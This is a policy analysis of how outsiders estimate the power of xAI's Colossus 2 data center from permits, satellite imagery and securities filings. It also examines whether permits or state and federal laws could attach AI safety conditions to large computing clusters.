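The choice of chip changes the result by only about 5%. Almost all of the gap between the two cases comes from the spare units and the cooling, so an engineer's drawing of the cooling system would improve the estimate more than a list of chip models would.

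### How Epoch AI reached 946 megawatts

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power by mid-June 2026, and has not changed that figure since. Its November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), lists Colossus 2 second to Amazon's New Carlisle site, which it lists at about 1,037 megawatts.

The estimate falls within the range calculated from the permit, but partly by luck. Cleanview examined a satellite image from mid-May and found that xAI had installed none of the 41 permitted turbines. The campus was running on the temporary turbines, which the permit doesn't cover. On June 15 it had 60 of these, rated at 1,506 megawatts in total, for which the same method gives between about 860 and 1,255 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the campus already had 239 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, five months before Mississippi issued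 the permit.

Epoch AI's figure depends mainly on SpaceX's own numbers. Besides the two clusters above, the filing described a planned expansion of at least 220,000 GB300 chips, drawing over 400 megawatts. The three together draw about 830 megawatts, and adding 14% gives 946 megawatts. Epoch AI used satellite images to judge whether SpaceX had carried out the expansion, and concluded that it had because the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900.

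Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling equipment in a high-resolution image and count the units and their fans. They then use a statistical model, built from the specifications of several hundred cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply this by the number of units to estimate how much heat the campus can remove, nearly all of which comes from the chips.

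Permits add details that a photograph can't show, such as the owner's name and the number of buildings still to come. At a campus that runs on grid power, the air permit for the backup generators also gives a rough idea of the campus's size, because owners often install enough generators to carry the full load. Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest campuses. Plans in permits also go out of date, so Epoch compares as many sources as it can find. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, six sources put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

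Epoch AI says the true IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, the range is about 676 to 1,324 megawatts, which is wider than the gap between the two cases in the table. The error is probably smaller for Colossus 2 than for most sites, because Epoch AI trusts estimates based on chip counts more than those based on cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's cooling estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of the values it could compare them with. But it adjusted its model to fit those values, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. When its analysts mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for another type, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't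 explain in detail how to analyze the images, so an outsider can repeat the calculations more easily than the counts of cooling equipment.

The method also works only for campuses that someone has found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

### Using the estimate to test a company's claims

On January 17, 2026, Musk announced in a post that Colossus 2 was operating and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". The NAACP quotes the post in a letter that puts the total capacity of the plant's 27 turbines at 495 megawatts. The campus had almost no grid power at the time, so even if every turbine had been running and no power had gone to cooling, it could not have run a gigawatt of chips for longer than its batteries lasted. Epoch AI estimates the campus's power at 239 megawatts that week.

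SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its securities filing, later gave a combined figure of 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as of the end of March. SpaceX calculated this by multiplying the number of installed chips by the power each can draw, and warned that it does not represent actual consumption. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks lawsuits and penalties, so the filing is probably more reliable than a social media post.

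The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much power a campus will need next. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power in early 2027. With cooling, the campus would need roughly 1,840 to 2,140 megawatts, which is 600 to 900 more than the 41 turbines can supply. TVA's new connection, which Musk put at almost a gigawatt, would cover the difference.

Now that the cluster is connected to the TVA grid, the air permit no longer sets an upper limit on its size. An observer also needs to know how much power TVA delivers. According to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), neither TVA nor SpaceX immediately answered questions about the expected peak.

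### Counting turbines from the air

The permit application for Colossus 1 covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed as many as 35 on the site. Although the application was accurate about the turbines it covered, it was not a reliable way to estimate how much power the data center had.

At Southaven, photographs at first confirmed what xAI had told the state in private. xAI's consultant reported 18 turbines in September 2025, and an aerial photograph from October 31 showed 18. The consultant then reported that nine more would arrive in December, and satellite images from February 2026 showed at least 27.

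The counts diverged that spring, when the plaintiffs' and the state's figures lagged behind the plant's growth. Cleanview came closer, counting 59 turbines in its mid-May image. The state's later list of arrival dates shows 54 on site on May 6 and 60 by June 15.

Official correspondence was slower than satellite imagery. In mid-July, Reuters used emails between regulators and xAI's representatives to report 59 turbines, but those emails were only as informative as a satellite image from two months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, notes that xAI had publicly acknowledged only 27, in January. By the day after the Reuters report, the site had 69.

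Counting the machines doesn't show how much electricity they produce. The consultant gave the state two different capacities for the same 18 turbines, 400.5 megawatts in September and at least 354 in November. A thermal camera helps identify which turbines are running because their exhaust is hot. In the October 31 thermal images, nine turbines were clearly running, five smaller models and four larger ones. At the consultant's higher ratings, those nine could produce at most about 180 megawatts.

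Epoch AI estimated the cluster's IT power that month at 239 megawatts, which would require about 290 to 335 megawatts with cooling. The cluster may have been running well below full load, the camera may have missed some turbines, or batteries may have made up the difference. A single image can't show which explanation is right, but a series taken at different hours over several weeks would give a much better idea of how heavily the company was using its chips.

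Equipment that looks finished may also be idle. Cleanview credits Colossus 1 with 300 megawatts of grid power because satellite images suggest that the second substation is complete. Yet the *Commercial Appeal* reported in August that MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to both Memphis campuses. Colossus 1 was probably equipped to take 300 megawatts well before it received that much power.

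### Names, secrets and missing applications

A person who searches Mississippi's permit database for xAI is unlikely to find the Southaven plant, because the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality lists it under the name of an affiliate, *MZX Tech LLC*. The database entry gives the industry code for electric services and a start date in April 2000, long before xAI existed. The entry seems to have passed from the old power plant to its new owner. In Memphis, the applicant was another affiliate, CTC Property LLC.

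The street address is a more reliable search term than the company's name, because a company can't disguise where its turbines stand. Company registrations can then connect the affiliate to its parent. The NAACP's letter lists MZX Tech's manager, Brent Mayo, and X.AI Corp. at the same address in Palo Alto, California. Mayo was also the xAI executive who had written to the state about the turbines.

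Companies may ask an air regulator to withhold trade secrets, but the Clean Air Act doesn't let them keep emission data secret. EPA defines emission data to include the information needed to work out what a plant emits and how much, so a turbine's size and permitted hours usually remain public. A regulator doesn't need the number of chips to calculate NOx emissions, so a developer can leave that number out of the application or ask the agency to redact it.

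Public-records laws have their own exemptions:

- **Mississippi.** When a record contains a company's trade secrets or confidential business information, the agency must notify the company before releasing it. The company then has 21 days to ask a court to block the release.
- **Tennessee.** Only the state's own citizens have a right to inspect public records. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar rule in Virginia in 2013. A researcher in another state, or a foreign government, may need a Tennessee resident to make the request.
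- **Federal agencies, including EPA and TVA.** The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, an agency no longer has to show that releasing it would cause the business substantial competitive harm. A separate law protects detailed engineering information about the grid that an attacker could use.

Non-disclosure agreements with local officials can delay disclosure further. But xAI kept the most out of public view by not applying for permits. At Colossus 1, its affiliate applied only after the turbines were running. At Southaven, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality exempted the temporary turbines in a letter, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025), which treated them as separate from the permanent plant. They therefore needed no application of their own, and the public had no draft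 permit to read.

xAI's first email to the state about those turbines didn't give their number, model, capacity or emissions. Those details exist in public only because the state asked the consultant follow-up questions and the NAACP then requested the correspondence. When the state invited comments on a draft permit in January 2026, the draft covered 41 turbines that xAI had not installed and none of the 27 that it had. Someone who read only the draft would have had a good picture of a future power plant and no idea that another was already running on the same land.

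### What no permit file shows

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality says that a data center typically needs permits covering air pollution, stormwater and, for some sites, water quality before construction. None of these permits depends on what the chips compute, so applicants have no reason to describe it.

| Question | What the files contain instead | Where an answer might come from |
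|---|---|---|
| Which model is the developer training? | The turbines' model numbers | The developer, or its securities filings |
| When does a training run start or end? | Dates for construction, and emissions totals over months | Hourly power data, but only as a hint |
| Has the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities? | Tests of exhaust gases | The developer's safety reports, or outside testers |
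| Could someone steal the model? | At most, the building's fences, doors and fire exits | A security audit, if the developer publishes one |
| Who uses the chips? | The owner of the land or the turbines | Announcements by tenants, or securities filings |

In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed in a filing that Grok 5 was being trained at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX was about to sell shares, and investors wanted to know what its computers were for. A private company with the same campus and permits would not have had to disclose which model was being trained there.

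Better monitoring could narrow the second gap. A continuous monitor in each stack, which Colossus 1's permit doesn't require, would show how hard the turbines were working from hour to hour. A sudden, lasting rise might mean that a large training run had begun, or that the company had switched on more chips or signed up a customer. Running finished models for millions of users also takes a lot of power at all hours, so emissions data alone can't separate training from other uses.

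The risk of theft is harder to judge from outside, because a thief could copy a trained model over a network without entering the building. The plans filed with a city's building department don't show who can log in. If a public agency holds a security plan, records laws often exempt it from disclosure because a thief could read it too.

### When another developer moves in

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 gives it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. According to SpaceX's filing, the agreements also cover capacity at Colossus 2, and Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 unless either side ends the agreements early.

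Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's total at roughly 325,000 chips, which would leave about 105,000 at Colossus 2. Google has rented about 110,000 more for $920 million a month. That contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to The Next Web. If Google's chips are also at the two Memphis campuses, Anthropic and Google together have about 435,000 of the roughly 660,000 chips there, or about two-thirds. Epoch AI's August list of Colossus 2's users included Anthropic and Cursor but not Google, so the location of Google's chips is less certain.

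The rentals also changed how each site was used. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that, according to Musk, xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 before it leased out Colossus 1. Neither the move nor the lease required new turbines, so the air regulator had nothing new to review.

An air permit applies to whoever owns or operates the polluting equipment. If SpaceX sold the turbines, the buyer would normally have to notify the regulator and take over the permit. Renting out the chips changes neither the owner nor the operator of the turbines, so the usual rule requires no notice. It is unclear whether any permit for the Memphis or Southaven turbines separately requires reporting new computing customers. That would be unusual, because a new customer doesn't by itself change the emissions.

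Zoning would not normally require notice of a tenant, since it governs land use and the building is still a data center. The utility would learn of a tenant only if the campus needed more power or missed a payment.

Shelby County opened a 30-day comment period on the operating permit for Colossus 1 in Memphis on April 7, 2026, but Anthropic's deal did not become public until May. People who commented in April had good reason to think the turbines would power Grok. SpaceX wrote in its amended filing that it intends to keep offering computing power to outside customers, so the tenants could change again without any change to the names on the permits.

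## Whether a permit could carry conditions about the AI being built

Shelby County would have had official notice of Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 if the turbine permit had required the owner to report new tenants. A permit could in theory ask for much more, such as proof that a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. The argument for using permits this way has five premises:

1. The developer cannot run a large cluster without the approval.
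2. The authority that grants the approval may lawfully consider AI risk.
3. The authority can get evidence about that risk and judge it.
4. It can check that the developer complies once the cluster is running.
5. The developer cannot simply build somewhere else.

A permit condition can fail because a single premise behind it is false. If state law limits a county to considering noise and traffic, for example, the county can't act on evidence about a model, even if that evidence is excellent.

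### Avoiding the approval

xAI's record is the best evidence against the first premise. The company opened Colossus 1 without a council vote or an air permit, and Colossus 2 without a load study. A developer that dislikes a condition on one approval can look for a route that avoids that approval, or split its chips among several sites that each fall below the threshold.

But every cluster needs electricity. A gigawatt campus has to connect to the grid or generate its own power, and xAI eventually applied for both permanent turbines and a TVA connection. A state could therefore bar anyone from supplying more than, say, 100 megawatts to computing equipment at one site, whatever the source, until the owner met the state's condition. This would take a new law, because separate authorities now handle the grid and the turbines.

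Regulators would find it harder to impose such conditions on existing campuses, because a campus with all its permits may not need another approval until it expands or a permit expires. A regulator could add a condition at renewal, but would have to be willing to close a running data center if the owner refused.

### What an authority may consider

Under present law, almost no approval could carry conditions about the AI being built. Zoning conditions must concern the land and its surroundings, air permits cover pollution, utilities have a duty to serve, and NEPA does not cover later misuse of a model. If a county board refused a data center out of fear of the AI, the board would probably lose in court.

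But most of these limits come from statutes, and a state legislature can change state statutes. States have broad power to protect public health and safety, so a legislature could create a new permit for large clusters or tell its utility commission to consider AI risk. Federal law might still block such measures, as it blocked part of California's plans for regulating nuclear power.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Utilities sued, arguing that Congress had left nuclear matters entirely to federal regulators. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), holding that Congress had given the federal government complete control of radiation safety but left states their traditional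 authority over land use, electricity prices and whether a new plant was needed.

The state's reason for the moratorium therefore decided the case. The Court wrote that a moratorium based on safety "falls squarely within the prohibited field". California argued that its concern was economic, because without a disposal site, waste could pile up until reactors had to shut down, at great cost. The Court accepted this explanation and declined to look for a hidden motive. It reasoned that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state that wanted to stop nuclear plants could in any case refuse them one by one on economic grounds.

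No federal agency licenses AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so states now have more freedom to regulate AI safety than California had to regulate radiation safety in that case. If Congress took over AI safety, the case suggests that a state could still refuse a data center because of an electricity shortage, even if some legislators' real concern was AI safety.

Refusing a data center campus over a shortage of electricity would be a poor way to improve a model, because the shortage can't also justify requiring tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The Court also wrote that California could not regulate how a nuclear plant operated, even for reasons other than safety. If Congress gave a federal agency similar control over AI development, a state might be able to stop a cluster from being built but have no say in what the developer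 trained on it.

The ruling also concerned a state legislature. A county or city would need clear authority from its state before it could rely on the same reasoning.

### Where federal preemption of AI rules stands

By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law that generally preempts state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The main attempts to preempt them had come from the executive branch.

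President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put at risk some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal consumer law would displace state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado, whose AI law was a main target, replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled.

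The order asks the president's advisers to propose a law that would preempt state AI rules, but tells them to spare lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state could argue that a condition on a data center's power supply counts as an infrastructure law. That argument would be fairly strong for a rule about reporting megawatts. If the condition required model tests, the administration could answer that the state was regulating AI development through a permit.

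In Congress, the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes their June 2026 draft, which would have stopped states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 and is still in committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Generally applicable state laws would still apply.

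Under that text, a state could probably still require every large electricity user to report its capacity. A rule that AI developers must pass an outside safety test would probably count as third-party auditing, which the bill would block. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. A state testing rule might then survive if it was judged more protective, but a developer could dispute that in court. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the floor version's chances there.

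### Evidence: what Cambridge's lay board could judge

A county health department employs people who understand exhaust gases but is unlikely to have anyone who can tell whether a model would help an attacker. AI developers would also know far more about their own models than any local official. This is a serious objection to the third premise, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a similar problem in 1976.

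Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genes from different organisms. Some scientists and residents feared that an altered organism could escape and cause disease. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA Research*, an account from the time. The moratorium covered only the riskier experiments, those requiring P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended it by four months.

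The council also set up a review board of residents. Cambridge Day, a local news site, reports that its seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and that none had done biology research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. In December they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under safety guidelines adapted from those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of the country's medical research.

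The Cambridge City Council made the recommendations law in February 1977. Its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required each laboratory to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee and train all its staff. These rules went beyond the NIH guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's note on the ordinance.

The episode shows that people without technical training can weigh expert evidence and write workable rules within a few months, if they have time and both sides make their case. Seven months would be a long wait for an AI developer, since xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in about four months.

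The parallel with Cambridge is weaker when it comes to the standard a permit would apply. The NIH had already classified experiments by danger and matched each class to a level of containment, so the board did not have to create its own system. AI has no equally settled federal classification for a county to adopt. The danger in Cambridge was also local and physical, which gave the city an ordinary public health reason to act, whereas misuse of a model trained in Memphis could harm people anywhere.

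An authority could rely on outside experts instead of judging the evidence itself. Utilities already do this when they wait for an electrical inspector's approval before connecting a new building. A state could likewise accept a certificate from a qualified AI tester. Cambridge later adopted a clause under which amendments to the guidelines' definitions take effect automatically unless the city's health commissioner acts on them within 60 days (Cambridge Public Health Department, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022). A state could use a similar clause to adopt new AI testing standards without passing a new law each time.

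Timing is a bigger difficulty, because officials usually approve a cluster before the developer has trained any model on it. They can examine the developer's earlier models and its plans, but checks on the new model have to wait until the cluster is running.

### Checking a running cluster

An inspector walking through a data center can't tell whether its racks are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and the operator can switch between the two without any visible change. Emissions and power data can't reliably distinguish them either.

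The operator's own records are more useful. A developer that owns its cluster has no cloud bills, but it has much the same hardware data that Heim and colleagues say would help a cloud provider recognize a large training run. A law could require the developer to keep those records and show them to an auditor, with penalties for false statements. The auditor could then check, without reading the developer's code, whether a large training run had taken place. The auditor would need much deeper access to confirm that the developer had properly tested the resulting model.

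Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electric utility, already has a separate rate category for large customers that run cryptocurrency and other blockchain systems. It can apply different charges if a customer declared another use and then ran blockchain computing. The comparison to AI is limited because a utility can identify cryptocurrency mining by its specialized machines, while AI developers use the same chips for training models and for running them for customers.

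A permit could also charge the developer a fee to cover the cost of inspections. The Economist's *One city's concern* describes an angry debate in Cambridge over whether the universities should pay for monitoring. When the council later extended its rules, Councilor Sandra Graham asked why the city should "pay for the profits of private industry", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

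Enforcement may be the hardest part. If the only sanction is to cut the power, officials may never use it, because it would also stop harmless work and the owner can argue that national security depends on the cluster. Daily fines that rise with the size of the cluster would be easier to impose, though they would have to be much larger than those in the Clean Air Act.

### The state line and the fifth premise

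In July 2025, the month Shelby County issued its turbine permit, an xAI affiliate acquired the site in Southaven, Mississippi, for Colossus 2's turbines, while the chips stayed in Memphis. Even if Shelby County had attached an AI condition to its air permits, xAI could have run Colossus 2 without applying for one of those permits.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues for national rules in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*. It cites a project that "received pushback in Memphis" and moved across the state line, where it still affected the same people. This description is somewhat overstated, because xAI kept both of its existing data centers in Memphis and added a third in Mississippi. The Southaven site also had the practical advantages of a former power plant. Opposition in Memphis may have influenced the choice, but the timing alone does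 not prove it.

The case still shows that a developer can easily separate the part of a project that an authority regulates from the AI chips. A condition on the building that houses the chips would have covered Colossus 2 wherever xAI put the turbines. xAI might then have put the whole campus in Mississippi, as it did with its third data center, but moving a data center costs more than running a power line across the state border.

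Neighboring cities can also copy a strict rule instead of competing to be the most lenient. Waltham, another city near Boston, passed its own recombinant DNA ordinance, and The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* reports that Somerville, next to Cambridge, considered a stricter one that would have banned the P3 experiments Cambridge allowed. Biotechnology companies kept coming to Cambridge despite its ordinance, and it became one of the industry's main centers.

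Companies wanted to stay in Cambridge to be near Harvard and MIT. An AI data center has no similar tie to a city, since its engineers can work from another state. It mainly needs power, fiber connections and land, and many counties can offer at least some of these. The universities could not move, so Harvard tried to change who made the rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that friction with Cambridge was a large part of why the university wanted federal control of DNA research standards. Congress considered such a law but did not pass one. AI companies facing dozens of different state conditions would have a similar reason to ask Congress for preemption.

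Whether a developer moves to avoid a permit condition will depend largely on how burdensome the condition is. A developer won't move a gigawatt campus to another state to avoid filling in a form, but might move it to avoid waiting several months for a safety certificate. If federal law imposed the condition, developers couldn't avoid it by moving to another state, though they could still move to another country.

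### Federal proposals that tie construction to AI safeguards

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill that would stop data center construction nationwide until Congress regulates AI. Sanders's office said the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

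The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very power-hungry server racks, even if their owners deny that they are for AI. On these sites, nobody could build or upgrade a data center until new laws did the following:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity";
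- share AI's economic gains with workers and prevent job losses from AI;
- let affected communities approve or reject a data center;
- keep data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and make them create union jobs.

The new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. In the meantime the energy secretary could inspect data centers, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

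The bill deals well with the first premise, because it covers construction whether the power comes from the grid or from turbines. It also avoids the legal limits on local authorities, since Congress would impose the pause itself. It leaves the evidence and the checks on AI models to a later law. The quarterly reports it requires would cover 11 subjects, including water use, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, but not which models a developer trains or who rents the chips.

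Under the bill, existing clusters could keep running at their current size during the moratorium. xAI, for example, could finish training a model on Colossus 2 but could not lawfully add chips there. The bill would require a safety review only before a product's release, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company uses internally or that someone steals before release.

To keep developers from moving abroad, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* objects that this would use up America's influence over chip supplies on labor and environmental goals that other countries may not share. It also calls the bill's definition of an AI data center too broad. The first objection is persuasive because a country that carefully tests AI models could still lose access to chips if it doesn't give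 communities a veto or require union jobs.

Such a pause can last for decades. *Resolved*, a debate guide to the Sanders bill, notes that the waste disposal condition in California's nuclear moratorium has gone unmet for that long. The Sanders bill sets several conditions, and Congress would have to meet all of them.

The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). But Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has since called for a national moratorium, and his party is about to take control of the House. States have acted on narrower grounds. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that New York paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of at least 50 megawatts, and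 that Maine's governor vetoed a similar pause.

The closest the federal government has come to putting AI conditions in a site approval was President Biden's order of January 2025 on leasing federal land, published as the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Applicants would have had to describe the advanced AI training they planned for the site and how they would secure it. The leases were then to require them to:

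- meet security standards for the site's equipment and data, including model weights, the files that make up a trained model;
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models developed, run or stored there;
- report who had invested in the data center and in the models.

The order avoided several of the problems with an ordinary permit. The government could set these terms as a landlord, its own specialists would help judge the evidence, and the evaluations could continue after the data center opened. But a developer could avoid the terms by building on private land, and the agreement committed it only to cooperate with evaluations, not to pass them. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, about three weeks after the agencies' deadline for choosing the winning developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting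 of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) criticized the order's diversity and climate requirements but not its AI evaluations.

### Arguments among people worried about AI

People who want stronger AI safeguards disagree about whether to use opposition to data centers as a way to get them. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but disputes many claims about data centers' environmental harm, doubts that anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would slow AI much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers moved elsewhere. Masley also thinks restrictions would mostly make AI scarcer and more expensive for the public, while companies kept training more powerful models.

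But Narayanan also estimates that the most advanced training happens on perhaps a dozen campuses, and he accepts that restricting one of those would matter more. A rule requiring testing at those campuses could also be useful without delaying AI at all, so his estimate of the delay has little bearing on it.

Masley's political objection applies to conditions as well as bans. Politicians could take credit for being tough on AI by opposing data centers, then see no need to regulate the models. The essay *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* adds that the bill could tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, and so make more important rules harder to pass.

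Others think the opposition is strong enough to be worth using. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, an essay also on LessWrong, would accept parts of a moratorium to win allies against AI companies, though it does not defend a moratorium as good policy. Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, writes that populism may be the only way to get attention for AI's most extreme risks, but that the coalition looks shaky so far.

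Few opponents of data centers seem to share these concerns, which makes the alliance harder to build. Masley cites a poll in which very few opponents gave reasons related to AI safety in response to an open-ended question. Brookings lists environmental effects, costs and unwanted neighbors as the most common worries. A local politician negotiating with a developer is therefore likely to ask for noise reductions before asking for conditions on AI safety.

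### Two model conditions

A state could start with a modest condition:

> The owner shall report the maximum power available to computing equipment at the site, from all sources, and the name of every company entitled to use a tenth or more of it. The owner shall report any change within 14 days. The authority shall publish the reports.

An ambitious condition would try to control the AI itself:

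> No one may supply more than 100 megawatts to computing equipment at the site until an approved independent tester certifies that the developer has tested its most capable model for dangerous abilities and that its safeguards meet the state's published standard.

| Premise | Notice of capacity and tenants | Safety tests before power |
|---|---|---|
| The developer needs the approval | True if a state law covers every large site. A condition in one type of permit would miss some projects | The same, but the developer has a much stronger reason to look for a way around it |
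| The authority may consider the matter | Probably, for capacity. Tenants' names would need a state law, because they have little to do with zoning or pollution | Only under a new law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably block a state version |
| It can judge the evidence | Yes. It receives a number and a list of names | Only with outside testers and an agreed standard. The model that the cluster will train does not exist yet |
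| It can check compliance | Partly. Meters, satellite images and securities filings would expose large errors, but a secret tenant could be hard to find | Not with a single certificate, which can't cover later models |
| The developer will not go elsewhere | Probably. Complying costs almost nothing | Doubtful. Each week of delay to 1,000 megawatts could cost about $190 million to $230 million in revenue, at Cleanview's rate |

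Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. A tenth of that would be about 95 megawatts, enough for a little over 40,000 chips. Anthropic's estimated 105,000 chips there would have required a notice, and so would Google's 110,000 if they are on that campus. Under the phrase "from all sources", xAI would also have had to report each increase in its power supply from Southaven, so opponents would not have had to rely on outdated turbine counts.

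Companies would probably object that their customer lists are confidential. The authority could answer that it needs to know whose work would stop in a power emergency. That reason doesn't depend on AI risk, so under *Pacific Gas & Electric* it could help the rule survive if Congress later took over AI safety regulation. The notice would show an AI regulator or a researcher which companies to ask, though not what the tenants were training.

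A condition requiring tests of AI models would need a different design to work. The state could connect the power once the developer had signed an agreement like the one in Biden's order, then require tests of each new model before its release or first major internal use. The state could enforce the later tests with daily fines, without having to threaten to shut down the whole campus. But an agency that understands AI models would then have to do most of the work, and it could apply the same rule to a developer that rents chips instead of building its own data center.
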